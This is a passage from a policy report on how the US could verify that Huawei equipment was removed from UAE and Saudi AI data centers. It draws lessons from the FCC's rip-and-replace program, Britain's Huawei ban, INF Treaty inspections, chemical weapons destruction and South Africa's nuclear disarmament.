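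G42's sale of its Chinese investments is also worrying. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and the phone maker Honor to show transparency. Bloomberg then reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. G42 no longer owned the shares, but the same man still oversaw them. Servers could likewise be moved from a G42 data hall to one run by an affiliated company.

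CSIS also pointed to e&, the state-owned telecom company formerly called Etisalat, which owned 40 percent of Khazna as of 2021. In February 2024, two months before the Microsoft deal, e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that covered its data centers. This shows that a major shareholder had a current relationship with Huawei and had made no promise like G42's, but it does not show that Huawei equipment entered Khazna's buildings.

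CSIS also considered it odd that China had not complained publicly about the removal, since it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps. It suggested that the Chinese and Emirati governments might have a quiet understanding. China's silence is weak evidence, because China had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with the UAE, including a large trading relationship and Huawei's remaining Emirati customers.

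The most serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China's military had then used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The newspaper cited two sources for Huawei's role, according to Middle East Eye. FDD, which wanted Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the transfer was illegal or whether G42 knew how China would use the technology.

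If the report is accurate, G42 was much more than a Huawei customer in 2022. But the events came before the promises of 2023 and 2024 and are not direct evidence of whether Huawei servers are still in its buildings. They are a reason to ask for documents rather than rely on the company's word.

American officials seem to have been satisfied, or at least willing to proceed. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reported that in June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the Microsoft deal a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei. Chhabra was endorsing the policy and did not certify that the equipment was gone. The Commerce Department approved the large chip sale less than a month after the Financial Times story. Microsoft executives told the CSIS researchers that Chinese companies would have taken the business if Microsoft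 had stayed away, which may be a good reason to do the deal but is not evidence that G42 removed the equipment.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 now answers security concerns mainly with a set of controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. When it won the November 2025 approval, G42 (2025) announced that this system would govern the new chips and described it as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. That phrase leaves open whether BIS reviewed the design, inspected a working site or did neither.

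G42 says the controls include restrictions on physical and remote access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation between the regulated systems and others. It has also announced plans for an additional monitoring system that would verify where each regulated American chip is, show who is authorized to use it and for what, and use cryptography to track its computing work. US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the approach could be "unprecedented," according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

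If the system works, it could help detect a diverted Nvidia chip, but G42's public descriptions do not mention any search for adversary hardware. The system tracks a known list of American chips, so it would not detect an unlisted Huawei switch. G42's documents also refer to "entity list restrictions." Huawei is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but that list mainly limits what companies can sell to Huawei, not what they can buy from it.

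Some of the controls could still help keep Huawei equipment out. Guards and access logs make it harder to bring in a device unnoticed, and separation limits what a hidden device could reach. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from NIST SP 800-53, a US government security catalog. One control in the catalog calls for an inventory of system components. If G42 adopted it, the company should have a current equipment list that an American inspector could ask to see. But the list might cover only the areas that house regulated chips and leave out the older halls where the Huawei servers used to be.

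Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) predicts that the compliance frameworks UAE companies have already built will shape what Washington expects from others in the region. If they copy G42's public model, they will have a detailed way to account for American chips but no stated method for finding Chinese equipment.

### Humain's different promise

Humain, the Saudi company that won chip approval alongside G42, has reportedly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. This promise is more like the one G42 made in December 2023 than G42's later claim that it had removed its Huawei equipment. Humain launched only in May 2025 and can fill new buildings with equipment from approved suppliers, so it may have had little to remove.

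A promise not to buy Huawei equipment is easier to check than a promise to remove it, because it needs no baseline inventory or proof of disposal. An auditor can compare Humain's purchase records with the equipment that arrives. But the promise covers less, since Humain could keep it while leasing Huawei equipment, taking over an older building that already contains some, or hosting a partner that brings its own. CSIS noted that Saudi Arabia was expanding its joint ventures with Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, so the last possibility is realistic. To rule it out, the US government would need a statement from Humain covering all the equipment in its buildings, whoever bought it.

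## What has removing Huawei and ZTE from telecom networks cost, and how is completion checked?

The United States has spent years removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from its telecom networks, and the public record of that work is far fuller than anything G42 has released. Under the rip-and-replace program, the FCC pays smaller carriers to remove, replace and dispose of the equipment. Congress ordered the program by law in March 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025). The participants are mostly rural phone and internet companies, along with a university and a Texas school district. All but one of the 86 participants have 2 million customers or fewer, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026).

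The work has been slow. By June 2026, almost four years after the FCC approved the applications, carriers had certified 42 percent of the projects as finished, and the FCC had completed final checks on fewer than 10 percent.

### What the program has cost

| When | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | About $1.8 billion | The FCC's first estimate, based on carriers' own figures |
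| December 2020 | $1.9 billion | Money that Congress appropriated |
| Early 2022 | About $5.6 billion | What carriers applied for |
| 2022 | $4.98 billion | Cost estimates that the FCC approved |
| March 2025 | $3.08 billion | What the FCC borrowed from the Treasury to fill the gap |
| May 29, 2026 | $1.49 billion | Carriers' claims that the FCC had approved for payment |

The first estimate was much too low. Congress opened the program to more carriers in December 2020, which explains some of the increase in cost, but it appropriated the $1.9 billion before anyone had applied. As a result, the FCC could give each carrier only about 39.5 percent of its approved costs in July 2022. Carriers complained for two years that they couldn't finish the work with that amount, and in December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the rest.

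The FCC repaid the loan on September 4, 2026, helped by a spectrum auction that drew $3.57 billion in winning bids (FCC, 2026). The public still paid for the program, since auction proceeds normally go to the Treasury.

The $1.49 billion comes from the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), which the agency sent to Congress on June 15. It is about 30 percent of the $4.98 billion in approved estimates and less than Congress originally appropriated. The figure is partial because more than half of the projects were unfinished and carriers can file claims for at least 120 days after their deadline. The final total could still be well below the approved estimates.

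These figures are a poor guide to the cost of emptying a data center, because the program pays for new equipment as well as removal, and the work can include building steel towers or flying parts to an Alaskan mountain site by helicopter. An operator that only had to unplug its Huawei devices and shred them would probably pay far less per device.

### How much of the work is finished

The 85 smaller participants filed 126 applications. By June 15, 2026, they had submitted a final certification, a signed statement that the removal work is finished, for 53 applications. They had begun close-out, the later stage in which the FCC's contractor checks payments, for 22 and completed it for 12.

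The program seems to have sped up in 2026, but by less than the press coverage implied. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compared the 53 finished projects with 13 six months earlier. But the outlet's May article, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026), had described those 13 as having started close-out. If that is right, the comparable rise was from 13 to 22.

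The number of finished projects also understates how much Huawei and ZTE equipment is gone, because a project counts as finished only when the carrier has removed the old equipment, disposed of it and installed a replacement. Several carriers had done the first two but not the third. In its extension order of May 1, 2026, the FCC noted that Advantage Cellular had removed everything and was waiting for three pieces of new equipment. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had removed and disposed of all its covered equipment but still had months of tower work ahead. Southern Ohio Communication Services had removed and replaced everything, but its disposal company had not yet quoted a price for hauling the old equipment away.

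That order gave more time to 27 participants, who held 65 of the 126 applications. The original deadline was May 8, 2026, one year after the FCC first distributed the borrowed money, and the new deadlines fell between August 6 and November 8. The FCC granted four more extensions in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. To get an extension, a carrier has to show that the delay is not its fault. The FCC had denied two requests in March because they lacked detail.

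The FCC identified the causes of delay from 80 status updates that carriers filed in the spring. About 35 percent reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent in the previous report. Labor shortages affected 15 percent, up from 9 percent, and weather also affected 15 percent, up from 4 percent. About 11 percent had trouble getting permits or access to sites. One carrier had to leave its old equipment on a tower because a migratory bird had nested there. The boom in AI data centers made some of the shortages worse. Viaero, a Colorado carrier with 22 applications, blamed data center construction for the scarcity of power distribution units, and another company could not get servers because of the worldwide shortage of memory chips.

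The largest participant, Level 3, is on a separate schedule. The FCC first turned it down for lack of money, then in April 2025 approved funding for about 30 percent of its estimated costs. Level 3 received its first payment on May 27, 2026 and has until May 27, 2027 to finish.

Most of the extended deadlines passed on November 8, 2026, so those carriers' certifications were due ten days later. The FCC had also required status updates by September 28, in which carriers with extensions had to confirm their finish dates, according to its *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of Their September 28, 2026* (2026). The June count is still the latest the agency has given Congress. The law requires a report every 180 days, so the next is due around December 12.

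### How the FCC checks the work

Checking starts with the carrier's application to the FCC, which serves as the baseline inventory. The carrier lists what Huawei and ZTE equipment it has and where, and submits a plan and timeline for removing it. The carrier also certifies under penalty of perjury that it will follow the program's rules.

After that, the carrier files a status update every 90 days, describing what it has done and what is delaying the work, and certifies that the update is accurate. The FCC publishes these updates with confidential details removed. Twice a year the carrier also files a spending report, which must account in detail for the equipment it has removed and disposed of and the replacements it has bought.

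To be reimbursed, a carrier submits claims with invoices. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm the FCC hired to administer the fund, compares them with a catalog of typical prices and asks about discrepancies. Carriers had filed 57,743 claims by the end of May 2026, and the FCC reports that less than 0.1% of the payments were improper. That is a good result for a spending program, but it measures whether the FCC paid the right amounts, and a carrier with perfect invoices could still have overlooked a Huawei router in a closet.

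The disposal rules are strict about the result and flexible about the method. A carrier must destroy the equipment so that it can never work again, and may not pass working equipment to another network, foreign or domestic. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021) recommends different treatment for three kinds of equipment:

- If a device processes and stores data, the carrier should wipe it, physically destroy it and recycle what is left.
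- If it processes data without storing any, as a radio unit does, the carrier can skip the wiping.
- Cables, brackets and cabinets can go straight to recycling.

Most of the Huawei equipment in a data center would need to go through the full destruction process. The FCC also recommends using an American disposal company that works in the United States and tracks each item from pickup to destruction. Carriers should keep detailed inventories, shipping records and certificates of destruction. They can use other methods, but the FCC may later decide that those methods were inadequate.

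A carrier has ten days after its deadline to file its final certification. If the work isn't finished, it can say it is still "in the process" and then has 60 days to file an updated certification. The remaining steps take much longer. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026), carriers with the May 8 deadline had until September 5 to submit their claims and until November 4 to file a last spending report. They could request close-out only after filing that report.

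Ernst & Young visits every participating carrier, after giving written notice, to confirm that the carrier spent the money properly and destroyed the equipment. The firm can visit at any time but usually waits until the carrier has begun close-out, six months or more after the removal work ended. For carriers whose deadline moved to November 8, 2026, the same schedule would put the last spending report in May 2027 and the typical visit after that.

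The visitors arrive after the equipment has been removed and disposed of. They can see that a rack no longer holds a Huawei router and check that someone issued a destruction certificate for the router. But the empty rack would look the same if the disposal company had sold the router instead of shredding it.

The visit is still the most valuable step because it is the only one in which the FCC's representatives look for themselves. In every other step, they rely on documents that the carrier supplies, some of which come originally from equipment vendors and disposal companies.

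### What the final certification leaves out

In the final certification, a carrier states whether it has removed, replaced and disposed of all the covered equipment that was in its network on the date it applied. For most carriers that date was in early 2022, so a carrier that certified in May 2026 was reporting on equipment that had been in its network more than four years earlier.

That statement does not cover equipment that arrived later. The 2020 law separately requires applicants to promise not to obtain any more covered equipment, even with their own money. Carriers also state in the final certification whether they have kept the commitments in their applications, so a carrier that installed a Huawei router in 2023 could not honestly say it had kept them. But the router would not be on the 2022 list, so an inspector working from that list would have no reason to look for it.

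The phrase "in the network" is also somewhat ambiguous. A carrier could argue that a spare router in a warehouse was never in its network.

The program also defines covered equipment narrowly, as communications equipment and services from Huawei and ZTE that the carrier had obtained by June 30, 2020. A Hikvision camera at the same site isn't included, even though Hikvision is also on the FCC's Covered List. The certification also doesn't cover carriers that never joined the program.

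These limits make sense for a program that mainly reimburses people, because the FCC needs a fixed list to decide what it will pay for. They would be serious gaps in a removal claim. The government approving the chips wants to know what is in the building on the day it approves them, and it can't learn that from a promise about the items on an old list.

### A wrong certification and two locked doors

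In July 2026 Texas 10, a small Texas carrier, paid $10,000 to settle with the FCC over a false final certification. The company had removed all its covered equipment but lost some of it and never found it, yet it certified that it had disposed of everything. According to the FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026), the company had not requested any money for removing or disposing of the lost equipment, and it was forthcoming once the agency asked about it.

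The company may simply have been careless. But the case shows that a certification can be accurate about removal and still be wrong about disposal, and that reviewing invoices helps little when the carrier has not sent one. The settlement does not explain how the FCC learned about the missing equipment.

On November 18, 2025, Ernst & Young arrived for scheduled inspections at six sites of Stealth Communications, a New York internet provider that had received about $38 million from the program. Stealth let the inspectors into only four. According to its own filings, the other two had held 67 pieces of covered equipment.

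The FCC warned Stealth in writing in April 2026. Stealth replied the same day, but the FCC blacked out the company's explanation in the published *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026). The FCC was not persuaded, noting that Stealth had offered no evidence and had known the date of the inspections in advance. On May 21, when inspectors still had not seen the two sites, the FCC proposed a penalty of $14,000, applying the standard $7,000 for refusing an inspection to each site.

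The $14,000 penalty is about 37 cents for every $1,000 that Stealth had received. The legal maximum for a single violation was $188,491, and the FCC kept open the option of recovering the program's money. Three weeks earlier, another part of the agency had given Stealth six more months to finish its work, citing the difficulty of getting permits to dig up New York streets. Nothing in the published documents shows that Stealth was hiding equipment, but a company that was doing so would have willingly paid $14,000 for six more months to keep it hidden.

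The FCC has stronger tools. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem must repay everything it received, leave the program and face referral to law enforcement. The agency has also withheld payments from two carriers, Flat Wireless and SI Wireless, during audits. In March, the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026) reminded carriers that they must keep their records for ten years after the last payment. Auditors can therefore still find a false statement long after close-out.

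The FCC told Congress that it had tightened its oversight partly because of recommendations from its inspector general. It is unclear what the inspector general found. The public list in FCC OIG (2026) has 39 recommendations that were open as of September 30, 2025, and none mentions the rip-and-replace program. The inspector general may have made the recommendations after that date, the FCC may already have carried them out, or they may be among the sensitive recommendations that the list describes only in general terms.

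### Britain's removal of Huawei

British operators have had to pay for the work themselves. In July 2020 the government announced that they could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. BT, the country's largest telecom company, expected to cover the cost with the roughly £500 million it had already set aside for an earlier, milder limit on Huawei.

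The government made the requirements legally binding in October 2022. It set an earlier deadline for the core, the central systems that control a network and carry its most sensitive traffic. After operators asked for more time, the government moved that deadline from January 2023 to December 2023. BT still missed it, though BT said only a small part of the work was left.

The telecom regulator, Ofcom, collects information from the operators and reports to the government, and a minister decides whether the operators have complied. The minister can fine an operator up to 10 percent of its turnover, which for BT would be around £2 billion. BT had plenty of money and faced a far more serious potential penalty than any American carrier, but it was still late. A shortage of funds explains much of the American delay, but replacing equipment in a network that has to keep running is slow even for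 a rich company.

### What carries over to a data center

A data center is much easier to clear than a rural phone network. All the equipment is in one building or a few neighboring ones, trucks can reach it, and the work doesn't require federal land permits. Inspectors could check the whole site in one trip instead of sampling a few towers. A wealthy owner such as G42 also can't blame a delay on waiting for Congress to provide funding. It could still have trouble buying replacements, because it needs the same memory chips and power equipment that held up the carriers, and it may not want to unplug an old Huawei switch until a new one arrives. A government could allow for this by tracking removal separately from replacement, which the FCC's count of finished projects does not do.

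Carriers have had trouble getting access to equipment on other people's property. Point Broadband had 1,500 customers with covered equipment on their premises, and it could not replace the Huawei routers at its own sites until those customers let its technicians in. A data center operator would have similar trouble with a tenant's locked cage. If its leases don't let it inspect or remove a tenant's equipment, it can't honestly claim that adversary hardware has been removed from the whole building.

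Reimbursement is the hardest feature to reproduce. Because the FCC pays to remove and replace the equipment a carrier declares, carriers have a strong reason to declare everything. The FCC's main worry is that they will claim too much, and the invoice checks are designed to catch that. A data center operator gets nothing for declaring another Huawei switch and must then prove that it destroyed the switch. It therefore has a reason to leave equipment off the list, and the approving government has to worry about omissions. Texas 10 had a similar incentive with its lost equipment, which it had not asked the FCC to pay for, and it did not mention the loss until the agency asked. Without reimbursement claims, the government would need other paperwork, such as the operator's purchase records, which an auditor could compare with its disposals.

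Much of the FCC's authority also applies only inside the United States. The agency can send an accounting firm into a carrier's buildings, make the carrier's contractors hand over confidential records, and refer a false statement to American prosecutors. In Abu Dhabi, the US government would have only the access that the operator and the host government had agreed to. Even the advice about disposal is hard to follow there, because an operator would have to ship its old Huawei equipment to the United States for shredding or use a local recycler that American officials may have no right to audit.

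The site visit, which the FCC usually leaves until close-out, would also have to happen before the United States approves a chip shipment. The FCC can pay first and inspect later because it has ten years to audit a carrier and demand its money back. With AI chips, the United States can refuse to send more to a foreign data center, but it has no easy way to take back those already delivered. The operator would need to know that it will get no chips if it refuses inspectors access.

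## How have arms inspectors confirmed that declared weapons were destroyed?

Arms inspectors have confirmed the destruction of thousands of weapons by checking the owner's list and then watching the owner destroy what was on it. The best-documented case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. Each country had to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, along with their launchers and support equipment, within three years of the treaty taking effect on June 1, 1988.

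The checks came in four steps, and each prevents a different error:

1. In the declaration, each side listed what it had and where. Without a list, a country could destroy some of its missiles and say it had never owned any others.
2. In the baseline check, inspectors compared the list with what was at the sites. Otherwise a false or careless list would have become the standard for everything that followed.
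3. Witnessed destruction kept the owner from hiding or selling a missile that it had reported as destroyed.
4. Later monitoring was there to catch replacements.

### Agreeing on the list

The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) includes the declaration, which gives the coordinates of each missile base and the number of missiles and launchers there on November 1, 1987. At Postavy, for example, the Soviet Union declared nine SS-20 missiles, nine launchers and nine fixed shelters for the launchers. Both sides updated the data when the treaty took effect and every six months afterward. They also had to report each elimination within 48 hours.

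The treaty allowed missiles only in the listed areas and facilities, or in transit between them for up to 25 days. A single missile found anywhere else was therefore enough to prove a violation, and no one had to count the others.

### Checking the list

Baseline inspections under the INF Treaty ran for 60 days in July and August 1988. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the US inspection agency's official history. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. Richter writes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the results generally confirmed the declared data.

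The host had little time to hide anything. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop moving missiles and equipment out of that site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. By contrast, Stealth Communications, the New York carrier that kept inspectors out of two sites, knew the date of its inspection in advance.

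An American team went to six Soviet elimination sites, picked one missile and one launcher of each type at random, and measured and weighed them. Later teams used these measurements to identify missiles. The two governments agreed on the smallest item of each system that inspectors could look for, so inspectors could ignore any box or room too small to hold it.

Many of the missiles were in other countries, which had to agree to the inspections. The United States signed an agreement with five West European governments three days after signing the treaty. Under it, a host government had 90 minutes after receiving the flight plan to approve the inspectors' flight. Similar consent from the UAE would be much easier to get before the chips shipped than after a dispute began.

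### Destroying the missiles

The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* specifies how to destroy each type of item. The Soviet Union had to blow up an SS-20 or burn its stages, then crush whatever was left. Crews had to cut the launcher mechanisms into two roughly equal pieces "at locations that are not assembly joints." A launcher taken apart at its joints could have been reassembled, as can a server whose memory and network cards have only been pulled out.

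Just before destruction began, an inspector confirmed the type and number of items and could look inside a missile's canister. If the crew burned a missile stage, an inspector watched it continuously until the fire was out. Representatives of both sides then signed a record of the items destroyed.

The protocol let the owner remove the nuclear warhead and guidance parts first, so the treaty eliminated missiles without eliminating warheads. A data center operator might similarly want to remove storage drives that hold customer data before handing over its servers. Unless the removal condition specified which parts could come out and what had to happen to them, the inspector would see only the less sensitive parts shredded.

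The protocol also required a country that lost a missile to report it within 48 hours and explain the circumstances, and it allowed the other side to inspect the accident site. A similar rule would have given Texas 10, the rip-and-replace carrier with the missing equipment, an honest way to account for its loss.

By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. The United States sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet eliminations, according to a later chapter of the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Each country also had to close its missile bases by removing the missiles, destroying their support structures and ending all related activity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections*. The other country then had 60 days to inspect the site, and both countries inspected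 every site that the other announced as closed.

### Leaving the pieces on display

Inspectors can sometimes confirm destruction after it has happened. Under the INF Treaty, the owner had to leave the wrecked foundations of missile shelters visible to satellites for six months, or until inspectors had visited.

Under the 1991 START treaty, which reduced long-range nuclear forces, crews destroyed heavy bombers by cutting off the tail and wings and cutting the fuselage in two. They left the pieces in the open for 90 days. The cuts had to be large enough for an analyst to tell from a satellite photograph that the aircraft would never fly again.

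Satellite images can't show the label on a server, but an operator could still keep the remains for inspection. The operator could drill through each circuit board, leave the serial number readable, and store the boards in sealed bins until an inspector arrived. Fine shredding is harder to reverse but leaves nothing to identify, so a witness must check the devices beforehand and watch them being shredded.

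### Watching the factory gate

The two countries also had to be sure that neither was building new missiles of the banned types. This was hardest at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and their canisters were similar in size and weight.

From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits around the clock. They could not go inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They weighed and measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and could image the cargo. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened to see the missile. One inspector told an interviewer that "it's up to the Soviets to prove otherwise," according to the history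 on the Federation of American Scientists site. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

The inspectors faced the same problem at former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the inspectors measured the neutrons coming from each canister and compared them with reference readings from both missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* notes that they could also choose one canister at random for the host to open, even if all the readings looked normal. This gave some protection against instrument error or clever deception.

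Each side could also make short-notice visits to current and former missile sites. The yearly quota started at 20 visits and fell to 10 in the last five years. By the time the inspections ended in May 2001, the United States had carried out 540 and the other parties 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

The ban on these missiles had no end date, but the inspections stopped after 13 years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts that the United States left the treaty in August 2019, saying Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated it. Russia denied this. By then, INF inspectors had been absent from Russian plants for 18 years. A data center operator's promise never to reinstall Huawei equipment would likewise be hard to check after the inspection rights expired.

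### The missiles that were not on the list

The INF inspections missed 72 SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had given to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, 24 to each, about two years before signing the treaty. The Soviet Union did not declare them, and the United States did not learn of them until 1990, according to Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

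The Soviet Union had declared 239 SS-23s of its own, so the 72 were nearly a quarter of the known total. American inspectors had visited Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but the treaty gave them access only to listed sites. The matter became known because East Germany announced in March 1990 that it was destroying some of its missiles.

US intelligence could not have corrected the Soviet list, because its own figure was far lower. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990) notes that a 1988 Pentagon publication had put the Soviet SS-23 inventory at "over 75." The Soviet Union declared 200 at signing and another 39 when the treaty took effect, and American officials accepted these figures.

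The Soviet government argued that it had broken no rule because the transfers came before the signing and the three countries were not parties to the treaty. The United States accused the Soviets of negotiating in bad faith. The Soviet legal argument had some basis, and a data center operator could make a similar one if it gave its Huawei servers to an affiliated company a month before the baseline date. A government can guard against this by asking for a record of transfers in the few years before that date, as well as a list of what the operator still has.

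The INF checks were excellent evidence that the declared missiles were gone, but weaker evidence that there were no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes checking declared uses of AI chips from making sure that there are no undeclared uses, and proposes different methods for each.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, required closer observation because chemical agents are harder to count than missiles. Once a plant has drained thousands of shells and neutralized or burned the liquid, nobody can tell from the waste how many shells there were. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore had the right to be at each destruction plant the whole time it operated and to use monitoring instruments there. Countries could choose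 their own destruction methods but could not bury the agents, dump them at sea or burn them in open pits.

The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons on July 7, 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect and 11 years after its final deadline. This brought the worldwide total destroyed to about 72,300 metric tons. The American program cost roughly $40 billion. Most of that money and time went into destroying lethal chemicals safely, often over the objections of people who lived near the plants. Shredding servers poses no comparable danger, so the program is a poor guide to how much money and time monitoring it would take.

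Inspectors under the convention also could not settle whether Russia had kept undeclared chemical weapons, even after two decades of watching it destroy the declared ones. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

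### How servers differ from missiles

The INF method worked well partly because missiles are few, large and hard to replace. Network devices are numerous, small and easy to replace, although their number may be the easiest of these differences to deal with. If G42 scrapped 170,000 devices, as the rough estimate earlier suggested, one inspector spending a minute on each would need about 70 weeks to check them all before shredding. Five inspectors could finish in about 14 weeks. By comparison, the American inspection agency had a budget of $120 million a year and up to 200 inspectors and linguists.

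The size of the equipment is a bigger problem. INF inspectors could skip anything too small to hold a missile part, but a Huawei network card fits in a coat pocket. A removal condition could set its own minimum size for what inspectors look for, such as a complete switch or server. That would make a search practical, but inspectors would ignore loose cards and chips.

Resale allows a kind of cheating that was hardly possible with missiles. INF inspectors recorded the type and number of missiles, which was enough because the Soviet Union could not buy an SS-20 to destroy in place of one of its own. Old Huawei servers are cheap and widely available, so an operator could buy a few hundred, have them shredded in front of an inspector and keep its own running. To prevent this, inspectors have to check a baseline inventory of serial numbers while the equipment is still installed, then match the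 destroyed servers against it.

Replacement is also harder to prevent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments should track AI chips from the factory because so few companies make them. That would not work for Huawei switches, because Huawei sells them openly in many countries and China has no reason to let American inspectors monitor its factories. Inspectors could only watch the data center's own loading dock, and a technician can carry a small router past it in a backpack.

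The two superpowers also had a reason to cooperate because each got to inspect the other. A data center operator gets no inspection rights in return for admitting inspectors, so its willingness to admit them depends mostly on how badly it wants the chips.

A hidden missile is also of limited use without a launcher and a trained crew. Its owner will eventually want to test it, which the treaty banned and satellites might detect. A Huawei switch left in a closet needs only power and a network cable, and it can keep working for years after everyone has forgotten it.

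## What happened when weapons were destroyed before inspectors arrived?

If an operator scraps its Huawei servers before telling the approving government, inspectors have to work out what happened from the remaining records, parts and witnesses. Weapons inspectors faced this problem in South Africa and Iraq in the 1990s. South Africa convinced them. Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its weapons but could not prove it, and several governments took the missing proof as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Inspectors later found similar gaps in the account given by Syria, which did still have weapons.

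### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh when its president ordered officials to dismantle them in February 1990. Workers melted down the highly enriched uranium from the bombs' cores. By September 6, 1991, they had returned all of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. Ten days later, an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect. It required South Africa to list all its nuclear material but not to explain what the material had been for.

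President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs on March 24, 1993. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), he had ordered officials a week earlier to destroy the program's documents, and they finished the day before his speech.

By then the IAEA had been examining South Africa's uranium for more than a year and was trying a new approach. Until 1991 it had mostly tested correctness, by comparing the nuclear material a country declared with what was on site. That method missed a large undeclared program that Iraq ran elsewhere while accepting IAEA inspections. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who worked as an inspector in both Iraq and South Africa, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that an Iraqi fertilizer plant turned out to be a major undeclared producer of refined uranium ore. The United States knew this when it bombed the plant in January 1991,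 but the IAEA did not.

Later in 1991, the IAEA's member states asked it to verify that South Africa's list was complete. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the US national laboratory PNNL, covers how experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol. This voluntary 1997 agreement gives the IAEA more power to ask questions and visit suspicious sites.

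### The uranium balance

South Africa first offered the IAEA the operating records of the pilot plant that had made its bomb uranium. The IAEA team did not think these were enough, so it also obtained the plant's accounts, records of its electricity use since 1980, and records of uranium moving between sites. The rules required plants to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

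The team used the records to check whether all the uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb work, was accounted for. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium. It does not create or destroy uranium-235, so the amounts should balance:

F × f = P × p + D × d + losses

Here F, P and D are the masses of the natural uranium, the enriched product and the depleted uranium, and f, p and d are the shares of each that are uranium-235. If the right-hand side is too small, the country may have left some enriched uranium off its list.

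The first calculation did not balance. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) suggests that the cause may have been poor measurement of the depleted uranium, because the plant's managers had thought it was worth little. There was so much of it that a tiny error could matter. If a plant had 300 metric tons, for example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content would make 30 kilograms of uranium-235 appear or disappear on paper, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

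Team members made four more visits and re-examined the records of particular production runs and shutdowns. South Africa also gave them old technical reports on chemical losses inside the plant. The team then estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, as a second check on the declared amount. In September 1993, the IAEA considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with both calculations.

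Neither IAEA report gives the size of the discrepancy in kilograms, before or after this work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining uncertainty was smaller than the amount of material needed for a bomb. A separate discrepancy at a plant that made reactor fuel was still unexplained in 1993. Kelley writes that the IAEA had officially finished verifying South Africa's initial list by 1995. That year, three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, published an account of the work, *Nuclear verification in South Africa*.

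### Leftover parts and a shed in the desert

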